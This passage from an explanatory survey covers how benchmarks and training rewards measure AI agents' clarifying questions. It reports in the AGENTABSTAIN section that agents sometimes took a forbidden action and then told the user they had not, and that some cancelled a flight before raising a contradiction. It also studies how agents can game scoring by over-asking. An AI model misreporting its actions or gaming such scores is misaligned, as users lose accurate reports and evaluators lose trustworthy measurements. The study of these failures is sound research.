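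| GPT-5.3 Codex | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.3 | 35.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.4 | 38.3 |

The two models that asked the most questions gained 14 to 15 points, while the two that seldom asked barely moved, a difference too large to be luck. If Scale had made the tasks easier to solve by guessing, the GPT models would probably have gained too. Scale may instead have made the question tool accept more phrasings or raised the step limit, which would fit the pattern better, but this is speculation. Whatever the cause, measuring progress from the April figure would be misleading. It is fairer to compare Claude Opus 4.6's score of 38 with the current leader's score of almost 80.

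That is still a large improvement in eight months, and much of it is recent. In a Scale Labs overview from October, only Muse Wonder 1.0 scored above 67.

More capable models don't always rank higher on HiL-Bench. Claude Opus 5 scored 57.0, behind MiniMax M3.1 Flash at 65.7, although it solved 99.4% of the tasks on a newer version of SWE-Bench Pro, where the instructions are complete. The two benchmarks have different set-ups, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but a model that can do nearly all of the coding evidently still lacks something that HiL-Bench requires. Claude Opus 4.8 also ranks below Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Sol ranks below GPT-5.5, although these differences are small enough to be noise.

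A score of 80 also doesn't mean that a model gets everything it needs 80% of the time, because it had three attempts at each task, and a principal normally gives an agent a task once. If all tasks were equally hard, a model that succeeded in 42% of single attempts would score 80.

An agent can also solve a task without asking about everything it needed to know. One coding task requires the agent to handle version numbers "appropriately", which could mean any of three strategies. An agent that asked about all the other gaps and guessed this one would be right a third of the time, or at least once in three attempts about 70% of the time. In a check using models from early 2026, the models couldn't solve the tasks without asking. Repeating the check with the current leading models would show whether this still holds.

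Developers can also tune their agents on the benchmark, since 200 of its 300 tasks are public. Trinh and colleagues have shown that training on such tasks can improve the questions a small model asks. Separate scores for the 100 private tasks would help show how much of the recent improvement carries over to new tasks.

### Changing the instructions

The ranking mostly uses SWE-agent, a research harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). Its prompt tells the model that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't resolve. Commercial products come with different instructions. In May 2026, Scale AI compared several of them using HiL-Dynamics, a tool for tracing what an agent did during a task.

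With default settings, Codex running GPT-5.5 reached a pass@3 of 7%, and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 reached 3%. Both products have a built-in way to ask questions but rarely used it. Some products' instructions discourage questions once the agent starts writing code after planning, which is when many gaps in its information appear.

The researchers then added guidance on when and how to ask, along with their own question tool. The best version raised Codex to 53% and Claude Code to 15%. Agents used the added tool much more effectively than the built-in one.

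The two products responded to different wording. Codex improved most when it was told that it "MUST ask" and would fail the task if it didn't, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. With the same wording, Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions, and its pass rate reached 12%.

Claude Code was more sensitive to a rule about inferring answers from the code. The original guidance let an agent not ask if it believed the code contained the answer. When the researchers changed the rule so that an implicit answer in the code was no longer enough, Claude Code's pass rate rose by 22%. This must be a relative increase, since its best result was 15%.

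So a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model can't ask good questions. GPT-5.5 found many of the gaps once it was told firmly to look for them. But the wording that helped Codex, though true of every task in the benchmark, would be false for much ordinary work, where an agent can often succeed without asking anything. Banning inference would also make a personal assistant less useful, because it would have to ask which restaurant its user means by "my usual".

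### Sorting removed facts by running agents

HiL-Bench withholds only facts that the agent needs. LHAW, Pu and colleagues' method for deleting information from tasks, also produces cases where the missing fact hardly matters.

A language model first divides the instructions into pieces of information. It gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, one for how badly the task would suffer without it (criticality) and one for how easily an agent could infer it (guessability). The priority for removal is

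priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

A piece of information scores 1 if it is essential and impossible to guess, and 0 if an agent could certainly guess it, however essential it is.

The method then deletes the chosen piece or replaces it with something vague, such as "the file". Vague wording can be harder for agents than deletion, because they often confidently assume which file is meant, while a missing instruction may be easier to notice. The released tasks use deletion.

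The scores are only predictions, so Pu and colleagues have agents attempt each incomplete task several times and sort the tasks by what happens:

- Critical: every attempt fails.
- Divergent: some attempts succeed, but they don't all end in the same state.
- Harmless (the paper's word is "benign"): the attempts all reach the same successful result.

In a fourth group, the deletion has changed the task into a different one. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", every attempt fails the original test, even though the agents have done the new task correctly. A language model identifies these cases, and the researchers discard them.

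The method produced 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany's tasks: 146 critical, 54 divergent, 15 harmless and 18 new tasks. After similar work on MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro, the researchers released 285 tasks: 121 critical, 94 divergent and 70 harmless. The researchers chose this mix, so it doesn't measure how often missing facts matter in practice.

Running agents is a better test than judging the wording of a request, but the labels depend on which agents are run and on chance. With three attempts, a task that agents can solve one time in five without the fact will look critical about half the time. Agents can also find some deleted facts by exploring files, and a better agent may find more of them, so a task that was critical in early 2026 could be harmless by now.

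### What asking recovered

Pu and colleagues then let agents question a simulated user, who answered questions about the deleted information and told agents to use their best judgement on anything else. The table shows pass@3 on the 100 MCP-Atlas tasks.

| Model | Complete | Incomplete | With asking | Runs with a question | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73% | 0.15 |
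| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50% | 0.15 |

Asking recovered 43% to 67% of the loss, depending on the model. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because the researchers selected tasks that three of these models had already solved. Those models therefore score 100% on the complete versions, but they would probably fail a few tasks if they tried again.

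The benefit of asking depended on what information was missing. Claude Opus 4.5 still solved 92% of the tasks that lacked context, such as which team a report was for, and asking did not improve this. When a constraint was missing, it solved 37%, and asking raised this by 41 points. Asking added 42 points when two pieces of information were missing, compared with 13 when only one was.

On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of its runs, and its score rose from 69% to 91%, slightly above the 88% it scored with complete instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of its runs, and its score stayed at 79%. On TheAgentCompany, where agents seldom finish a task even with complete instructions, asking added 4 to 7 points.

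"Gain per question" is the percentage points gained divided by the total number of questions asked in all runs. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 points. Sonnet asked 186 questions, or about six for each additional task solved, while GPT-5.2 asked about 480, or fifteen for each. Pu and colleagues conclude that the strongest agents get the most from each interaction rather than interrupting often.

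That goes too far, because an agent can get a high ratio by hardly asking. An agent that asked one question in 300 runs and solved one more task as a result would have a ratio of 1.0 per question, about six times Sonnet's. Similarly, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest ratio in the study, 0.24 on TheAgentCompany, but it asked in only 18% of its runs there and gained less than 5 points.

Whether an extra solved task justifies fifteen questions depends on how much the task is worth and how much each question burdens the principal. Pu and colleagues leave combining the two to future work. But Sonnet gained as much as GPT-5.2 with far fewer questions, which suggests that many of GPT-5.2's questions were unnecessary.

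### Can a model do well by always asking?

Every HiL-Bench task is missing information, so an agent never has a reason to finish one without asking. A model could learn to always ask and do well on the benchmark while annoying its users.

Ask-F1 includes precision, so useless questions lower the score, but the penalty is mild unless there are a great many of them. An agent that asks ten questions on every task and resolves all four gaps has 40% precision, 100% recall and an Ask-F1 of 57%, about the same as the best score in April. If it needs twenty questions to resolve them, its Ask-F1 is still 33%, slightly higher than GPT-5.4's score on database tasks, where it asked fewer than two questions per task.

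The ranking doesn't include even this penalty. It orders models by pass@3, which useless questions don't lower as long as the agent finishes within its step limit.

Precision is also higher when every task has gaps. Suppose an agent asks five questions on every task, and on tasks with four gaps, four of those questions find them. On HiL-Bench, its precision is 80% and its Ask-F1 is 89%. If only one in five of its principal's tasks has gaps, the agent asks 25 questions over five tasks and only four are useful, so its precision falls to 16%, a drop the principal could not have predicted from its HiL-Bench score.

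Even so, a model can't do well just by asking questions. The tool doesn't answer broad questions, and most gaps don't appear until the agent has explored. In April, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more than six questions per database task and still missed 41% of the gaps. Claude Code passed only 12% of tasks when it was told that it must ask. A model that scores near 80 can find gaps and ask about them precisely, which is the harder part of the problem. The benchmark doesn't measure whether it also avoids unnecessary questions.

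LHAW partly fills this gap with its 70 harmless tasks, where an agent that asks is usually wasting the user's time. Matsnev's tests and iPrefBench also contain requests or details that the agent shouldn't ask about. Scale could easily add the missing control to HiL-Bench, because a complete version of every task already exists. It could give agents those versions along with the question tool and count their questions.

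## Measuring whether the questions mattered

Ask-F1 gives every missing fact the same weight, which is reasonable on HiL-Bench because the agent needs them all. But the bakery's dispatcher knows hundreds of things about tomorrow's round, and most of them wouldn't change it. An agent could ask twenty questions, get true answers, and still send a van to a locked gate. A count of recovered facts might rank that agent above one that asked only about the gate.

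Ask2Decide, a benchmark Tang and colleagues released in November 2026, separates facts that change the best decision from those that don't. In each of its 43 planning tasks, the agent gets a short request, the existing records and a solver, a program that finds the best plan for a fully described problem. An operator, played by a person or a language model, holds the facts missing from the records. The agent questions the operator and submits a plan, which it can revise up to twice if the operator rejects it.

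The operator answers only questions about particular objects, so that the agent can't get every fact with one question. For example, the operator answers "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?" but not "Any other constraints?"

### The regret of not knowing a fact

The researchers use a solver, rather than anyone's judgement, to calculate how much each hidden fact matters. They first assign each plan a loss. A plan that can't be carried out has a loss of 1, and any other plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible plan, up to a maximum of 1.

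Now take one hidden fact, h, and let S be the other hidden facts that the agent already knows. The agent has to commit to a plan x without knowing whether it faces problem θ_S, in which h doesn't apply, or problem θ_(S+h), in which it does. If ℓ is the loss, the regret is

Δ_h(S) = min_x max{ ℓ(x; θ_S), ℓ(x; θ_(S+h)) }

Each plan's worst-case loss is its loss in whichever of the two cases is worse for it. The regret of not knowing h is the smallest worst-case loss among the plans.

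Suppose the shortest delivery round is 100 km but reaches the school when the gate may be locked, and the shortest round that avoids this is 120 km. The first round has a loss of 1 if the gate is locked. The second has a loss of 0.2 if the gate is open and 0 if it is locked, so it is the safest plan, and the regret is 0.2.

Unlike the value of information, regret doesn't depend on how likely the fact is. If the gate were locked on only one morning in a hundred, an agent that took the shorter round without asking would have an expected loss of 0.01, so asking could gain at most 0.01. The regret would still be 0.2. When both are measured on the same scale, regret is an upper limit on the value of information, because the safest plan's average loss can't exceed its worst loss. If the regret is 0, the value of information is also 0, whatever the probability.

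A fact can make the best possible result worse and still have a regret of 0 if it doesn't change the best decision. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same. The true price of maltose lowers it from $5,110 to $2,800 and changes the best blend, so that fact has a regret of 0.093.

### When one fact makes another matter

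In another task, the agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles and tries to keep the total distance short. Tang and colleagues calculate the regret of each fact twice, first for an agent that has only the records and then for one that knows all the other hidden facts.

| Hidden fact | Regret with only the records | Regret with all other facts known |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, not 11:40 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
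| No ride may last more than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that values questions one at a time, using only the records, would see no reason to ask about the ride limit, because the same plan is best with or without it. But once the other facts apply, the limit makes the shortest possible plan about 14% longer. The agent booking a restaurant for a client and a director had the same problem. The deadline for vehicle 1 looks decisive at first but hardly changes the plan once the agent knows everything else.

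The researchers call the deadline for vehicle 2 a twin. It has the same form as the deadline for vehicle 1 and sounds just as important, but it doesn't change the best plan. The benchmark contains 95 twins and 131 facts that do change the best plan when the agent knows the other facts. An agent that asks indiscriminately should learn both kinds at about the same rate, so a difference shows that it is choosing its questions.

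These labels rely on hindsight. The agent doesn't know that vehicle 2 is due back at 10:40 until it asks, and if the answer had been 9:30, the plan might have had to change. A sensible agent would therefore still ask about some twins. The researchers suggest testing an agent that chooses its questions by regret. Until someone does, we don't know how large a difference between the two rates to expect from a good agent.

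### What the agents found out

The four models produced an infeasible first plan on 5–28% of tasks when they were given every fact in advance, and on 58–98% when they had to ask for the missing facts.

| Model | Questions per task | Infeasible first plans | Loss of first plan | Loss with all facts given | Loss after revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
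| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions. Before their first plan, the other three models learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins. Each model attempted each task only once, so this small preference for the facts that mattered is uncertain.

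The preference disappeared on the 17 large tasks for which the solver could prove the best plan. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task there and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins. Large tasks have many more vessels, flights or clients to ask about, so an agent that can't tell which ones matter is likely to run out of questions. These 17 tasks were also difficult when there was no need to ask. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had an average loss of 0.59 on them even when it had every fact.

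An agent whose plan is rejected learns that something is wrong, so it can recover more easily without having asked good questions. GLM-5.3 Flash cut its loss from 0.98 to 0.62 this way. The other three models had first plans of very different quality but finished within 0.03 of each other. Tang and colleagues therefore use the first plan to measure how well an agent asks, and report the last plan separately. The last plan may matter more to a dispatcher who checks every plan before the vans leave, but not to one who learns of a problem with the gate from a driver.

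### Calibrating the simulated operator

These results come from a simulated operator, so they depend on how closely it resembles a person. The researchers checked the resemblance against their 79 sessions with the 19 human participants, which covered 22 of the tasks. People left out the correcting fact in 43% of their replies to wrong plans, but an ordinary language model with the same facts and rules did so in 7%.

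The ordinary simulator seems to have made the first plan harder to get right but mistakes slightly easier to repair. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent, the first plan was infeasible in 48.5% of runs with the simulator and 32.9% of sessions with people. The last plan was infeasible in 6.1% and 7.6%, respectively. These differences run in opposite directions, so no single correction to the scores would fix both.

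The researchers then built a calibrated operator, CalOp, which produces a reply in three steps:

1. A program chooses how to behave, at random but with the frequencies observed in nine of the participants. For example, it may reject a plan without giving a reason, hint at the problem or state the missing fact. It also sets a target length.
2. A language model selects the facts that the agent's message asks about.
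3. A second call to the model writes the reply, using people's replies from other tasks as examples of style.

CalOp left out the correcting fact in 48% of its replies to wrong plans. Across 11 measures, including reply length and the number of facts disclosed, it differed from people by about 21% on average, compared with 40% for the ordinary simulator. The 21% figure is probably slightly too low, since half of the human replies in the comparison came from the participants whose behaviour CalOp copies. About 1% of CalOp's answers were wrong or invented, while the ordinary simulator made no such errors.

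It is less clear that CalOp gives agents more realistic scores. The average loss of the last plan was 0.117 with people, 0.100 with CalOp and 0.085 with the ordinary simulator, but 22 tasks are too few to tell whether these differences are real. The ordinary simulator came closer than CalOp to matching people on the share of last plans that were optimal. But the main result doesn't depend on which simulator is used. In a test on 24 tasks, DeepSeek's first plan was infeasible on 14 with the ordinary simulator and 16 with CalOp, but on only one or two when the operator gave all the facts at the start.

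The participants also had the hidden facts in front of them, and an optional helper could point out which one a question concerned. This was meant to put them in the position of an expert who knows the day's facts by heart. But a dispatcher who has known about the gate for years has no such list to look at, and may not think of the gate even when asked a closely related question. The participants were passing on facts they could see, so the 43% may be too low for facts that people take for granted.

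### Simulated and real customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison so far between simulated users and people. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer in the 165 tasks of τ-bench, all with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, with success rates as high as 77.8%.

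One likely reason is that the simulated users volunteered more information than real ones do. A simulated customer tends to start with a full name, an email address and an order number, while a real one may just ask for help with a return. If the customer supplies everything, an agent that never asks questions can look as good as one that asks well. HiL-Bench's question tool avoids this problem by giving information only when asked, but its answers never leave out a fact that a real manager might forget, such as an allergy.

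Using a more capable model to play the customer didn't reliably help. Zhou and colleagues also wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on what they had learned about real customers. The prompt made some behaviours more realistic, but the model's overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

Real and simulated customers can differ in other ways too. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They grouped the tasks by how often GPT-4o had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. With American customers, it succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and only 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs.

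Part of the first difference is probably luck, because an agent that solves a task one time in five will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time. This kind of luck doesn't explain the second difference, but each group contained only three tasks.

The agent also succeeded less often with customers who spoke African American Vernacular English (39%) than with those who spoke Standard American English (51%), so a simulator calibrated on one group may be wrong for another. Across all 115 shop tasks, swapping only the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 points.

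Seshadri and colleagues then looked for the causes of 45 failures with people and 45 with simulators. They attributed 62% of the failures with people to the customer alone, compared with 40% of those with simulators. The reasons included ambiguity, misunderstandings and partly followed instructions, problems that clarifying questions are supposed to solve.

### Questions about things the user has already said

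An agent can also waste its questions on what it already knows. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *PersonaCUABench* with 74 browser tasks, such as comparing products or hiring a freelancer. A language model played one of 44 invented people, rewrote the request in that person's words and answered the agent's questions. The rewritten request might omit requirements, describe them loosely or add new ones.

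The nine agents asked 609 questions in total. Only 24% concerned a requirement the user had omitted, while 53% concerned one the user had already stated and 23% concerned no requirement at all. Some of the questions about stated requirements were probably welcome, because when users asked to review an action before the agent took it, agents usually did ask, mostly for confirmation. A test of how agents obtain facts should count these requests for permission separately.

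The researchers also made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question on every task before acting. This didn't help with the rewritten requests, where it completed 42% of the work instead of 43%. On tasks that required an action and where the request was already complete, success fell from 58% to 47%.

The simulated user caused much of this damage. In the main experiment, 78% of its answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant, and the four invented users answered 2025 or 2026. The website had data only for 2024, so all four attempts failed. The agent passed when it received the original request and didn't ask. The experiment therefore can't show how much the extra questions would have helped with a reliable user.

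Better questions would have solved only part of the problem. Li and colleagues examined the 1,230 runs in which a model scored lower than it did with the original request. In 17%, the only requirements the agent missed were ones the user had never mentioned. In 60%, the agent acted on something the user had said but got it wrong.

### Pairing tasks to do with tasks to hold back from

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks for *AGENTABSTAIN* to test whether an agent knows when to go ahead and when to stop. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other is the same except for one change to the instruction, the records or the tools, which means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. The change might remove a required detail, make two records conflict or disable a tool.

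An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%. One that acts at random with probability p gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and the average was 45.7%. On average, models were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and 59.1% of those they should hold back from. If the two abilities were unrelated, a model with these averages would get about 48% of pairs right, close to the actual 45.7%. So a model's skill at carrying out tasks seems to be a poor predictor of whether it knows when to hold back. The results date from about May 2026, and the newest models may well do better, as they have on HiL-Bench.

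The combined score also hides differences between models. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, almost the same as Gemini, but Gemini was right on 90.5% of the tasks it should have carried out and 65.4% of the others, while Claude was right on 76.5% and 79.0%.

Models sometimes notice the problem only after they have acted. One task was to cancel and rebook a flight under contradictory conditions, and seven models cancelled it before they raised the contradiction. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it took the action and then told the user that it hadn't. Liu and colleagues check the agent's actions as well as its words, so they count these failures, which an evaluator who read only the final message would miss.

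The benchmark covers more than missing facts, and it counts a correct refusal as much as a correct question. Nobody answers the agent's questions, so the test doesn't show whether the agent would have asked for the right thing.

### Why Claude Code stops to ask

Data from real use avoid the problems of simulated users, but they make it harder to tell whether a question was needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) included a large sample of sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. A blog post about the study by the software company Cosmic says that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

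Claude itself sorted the reasons for 500,000 stops and 500,000 interruptions. The most common reasons for stopping were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

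More than a tenth of the stops were for permission rather than a fact. Offering a choice may draw out a preference the user has never put into words, or it may hand back a decision the user wanted to delegate. The category doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

Claude Code asks more often on harder tasks, and Anthropic suggests this is because it has some sense of its own uncertainty. An agent with no such sense could show the same pattern if harder tasks take more steps. If it stopped to ask at random, with a 1% chance at each step, it would ask in about 5% of turns with five steps and 14% of turns with fifteen. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it stops.

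A count of stops also leaves out the questions the agent should have asked but didn't. Interruptions offer some evidence of these, since users made 32% of them to supply missing technical context or corrections. Some of those users were probably giving Claude Code a fact it could have asked for, but others may have been correcting an ordinary mistake.

### What a sound measurement needs

A test of whether questions helped has to compare the agent's results with and without them, then subtract the burden on the principal. Suppose that burden is equivalent to 5 points per question. An agent that gains 30 points per task by asking two questions has a net gain of 20. Another agent that asks one question on every other task and gains an average of 10 points per task has a net gain of 7.5. The second agent gains more per question (20 points versus 15), but the first is more useful because its net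 gain per task is larger.

The tasks should include complete requests and irrelevant facts in roughly the proportions the agent will encounter in its work. Evaluators should judge each question by its average value over the answers that were plausible when the agent asked. Ask2Decide's solver could compute this average if each fact had several possible values with probabilities, which would also remove most of the hindsight from its labels.

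The checker also has to score runs by what the principal wanted. In 11% of the runs that Li and colleagues examined for lost points, the agent had stopped because the user wanted a draft or a chance to review it, and this was counted as a failure. Asking users whether the task succeeded doesn't fully solve this. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people rated as successful 71% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check and about 67% of those that passed. The automatic check may have been too strict, but customers also can't see whether the agent changed the right order in the database.

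Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and difficulty level. If the agents' ranking changes, the simulated result was misleading. These people should be different from those used to calibrate the simulator. For situational facts, some should be real dispatchers or managers working from memory.

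In ordinary use, companies could also have the agent record, before asking a question, what it would do without an answer. They could then see how often answers changed the action. A low rate wouldn't prove that the questions were wasteful, because a question about an allergy can be worthwhile even if the answer changes the order only 2% of the time. Evaluators would have to weight each change by how much it mattered and average over many questions. To find questions the agent failed to ask, they could take a random sample of finished tasks, show each principal the agent's assumptions, and ask which were wrong.

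## Training agents to ask well

Telling a model to look for missing information makes it ask more questions, but many of them are needless, and the wording that works differs between products. The alternative is to train the model to judge when a question is worth asking. Training reinforces whatever behavior is rewarded, so the result depends on how asking questions affects the reward.

### Why ordinary training discourages questions

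Most chat models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies to the same message, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that the raters see only the next reply. A clarifying question looks incomplete to them, while an answer that assumes one reading of the request looks finished, even if the user meant something else. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is why chat models seldom ask, and their experiments give the idea some indirect support.

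Agents also learn from tasks with an automatic check, such as whether their code passes its tests. Elfeki and colleagues object that such a check gives a lucky guess the same score as an answer the agent made sure of. Even so, training should favour asking in the long run if the agent can get a reply. When two readings are equally likely, a guess scores 1 half the time, while an agent that asks and gets a reply scores 1 every time. But when the training tasks come with complete instructions and nobody to reply, a question only uses up a step. The check also gives every failure the same score, so a guess that is right nine times in ten does well in training, even if the tenth would make a lunch guest seriously ill.

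A simulated user doesn't solve the problem by itself. Huang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B on task results alone, then tested it on questions with a necessary condition removed. Its accuracy rose only from 38.7% to 39.7%, and it recovered all the missing information in 24% of cases, the same as before training. Imitation can also fail, as when Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, fine-tuned a model on sample conversations that contained clarifying questions and it never asked one in testing.

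### Judging a question by the conversation that follows

Zhang and colleagues delay the user's judgement of which response was better until the user has replied to the clarifying question and seen the model's next answer. They simulated this with factual questions for which human annotators had already given several acceptable answers. Each answer represents one simulated user, and a candidate question's score is the share of those users who end up with the answer they expected.

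Suppose four managers each type "order lunch for the team", and three of them mean the sales team. An agent that orders for sales at once satisfies 75% of them. If it first asks which team they mean, it can satisfy all four. If it asks whether they want napkins, it still has to guess the team, so it also scores 75%. The researchers break ties in favour of acting, so they rate ordering at once above asking about napkins.

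The table gives F1 scores on 1,960 test questions. The scores compare the model's answers with the ones users expected. The last three versions always ask and differ only in how the researchers chose between candidate questions during training.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Sample questions only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Questions ranked by a single-reply reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
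| Questions ranked by the final answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The single-reply reward model was trained on more than 3.8 million comparisons, but it clearly improved the questions of only one of the three models. Ranking by the final answer added another 4 to 6 points.

The same experiments provide less evidence about when to ask. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer asked on 56% of the test questions and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when the same share of questions was chosen at random for clarification. Always asking also raised the score on questions with only one reading, from 25.4 to 38.3, although these had nothing to clarify. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer in general. Another possible explanation is that the simulated user had seen the right answer and hinted at it. The researchers threw out replies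 that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still have given strong hints.

*STaR-GATE* (2024) took a similar approach a few months earlier. Its model questions simulated users with different personas and is trained on the questions that make a reply suited to each user more likely. Li and colleagues object that the method selects whole conversations, so it doesn't identify which of several questions brought out the missing fact.

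Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations. For each possible reply, their method simulates several ways the conversation could continue and averages the reward over them. The reward for a whole conversation is

task result − min(λ × tokens, 1) + rating of the interaction

Tokens are the pieces of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets how much each one counts. A language model gives the rating, from 0 to 1. A clarifying question has no immediate benefit but can improve the task result a few turns later.

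They trained Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. Coding success rose from 11.0% to 13.0%, maths accuracy from 12.5% to 16.5%, and similarity to the intended document from 35.0% to 36.8%. The headline improvement of 18.5% is the average of these three relative gains. Interactivity ratings rose by 46%, but interactivity was part of what the training reward measured. The better evidence comes from 201 people who wrote documents with one of the assistants. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time.

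### HiL-Bench's reward for each question

In a conversation with many turns, a reward that arrives only at the end gives little guidance about any particular question. Elfeki and colleagues therefore reward each question separately. A question that targets one of the task's listed gaps earns 0.3. An irrelevant question, or one about a gap the agent has already filled, loses 0.1. At the end, the agent also receives a reward equal to the share of gaps it found.

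Suppose a task has four gaps and the agent asks five questions, three of which target different gaps. The agent earns 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7 for its questions and 3/4 = 0.75 for the share of gaps it found, for a total of 1.45. The table compares this with other ways of handling the same task.

| Questions asked | Gaps found | From the questions | From the share | Total | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
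| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 40% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 1.45 | 67% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 100% |
| 20 | 4 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 33% |

Because of the reward weights, an agent that asks twenty questions to find four gaps scores slightly higher than one that asks a single good question and stops, although its Ask-F1 is lower. If a share p of questions find a gap, the average question scores 0.3p − 0.1(1 − p), which is zero at p = 25%, so an agent can waste three questions out of four without losing reward on this part. With four gaps, each new one found also adds 0.25 to the final share, so asking raises the total reward as long as a question has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.3 would discourage over-asking by lifting the two thresholds to 50% and 35%.

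The reward doesn't depend on whether the agent completes the task, so any improvement in the pass rate is a side effect of asking better. The researchers trained Qwen3 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 120 tasks from one domain and tested it on 30 other tasks from each domain.

| Ask-F1 on | Before training | Trained on the other domain | Trained on this domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database tasks | 18% | 30% | 46% |
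| Coding tasks | 4% | 12% | 21% |

The pass@3 rate rose from 11% to 24% on database tasks and from 1% to 7% on coding tasks, though 7% of 30 test tasks is only about two tasks. Just under half of the gain in Ask-F1 carried over to the domain the model hadn't trained on.

Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve, rather than habits specific to databases or code. The transfer between the two domains is consistent with this, but it would also be consistent with the model learning to ask several specific questions on every task. That habit would improve results in both domains, because every task has several gaps and the same question tool. Including tasks with no gaps, a control that HiL-Bench lacks, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

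### A reward for information about the goal

HiL-Bench's reward needs a list of gaps, which specialists had to write. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, need only a statement of what the user wants. They train a separate model, the clarifier, which watches the agent's tool calls and may put a question to the user after each one. If x is the conversation so far, Q the question, A the reply and G the user's true goal written out in L tokens, the reward is

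R = (1/L) log P(G | x, Q, A) − (1/L) log P(G | x)

P is the probability the clarifier itself assigns to the text of the goal. The reward is 0 if the clarifier doesn't ask, and log 1.5, or about 0.41, if the exchange raises that probability from an average of 20% per token to 30%.

The clarifier was Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and its training data came from 500 shop tasks in τ-bench. The table shows the percentages of the 115 new shop tasks and the 50 airline tasks that the agent completed.

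| Clarifier | Shop | Airline | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 14.3 | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5 | 13.3 | 4.2 |
| Rewarded by a judge of question quality | 18.3 | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| Rewarded by information gain | 18.3 | 17.3 | 1.3 |

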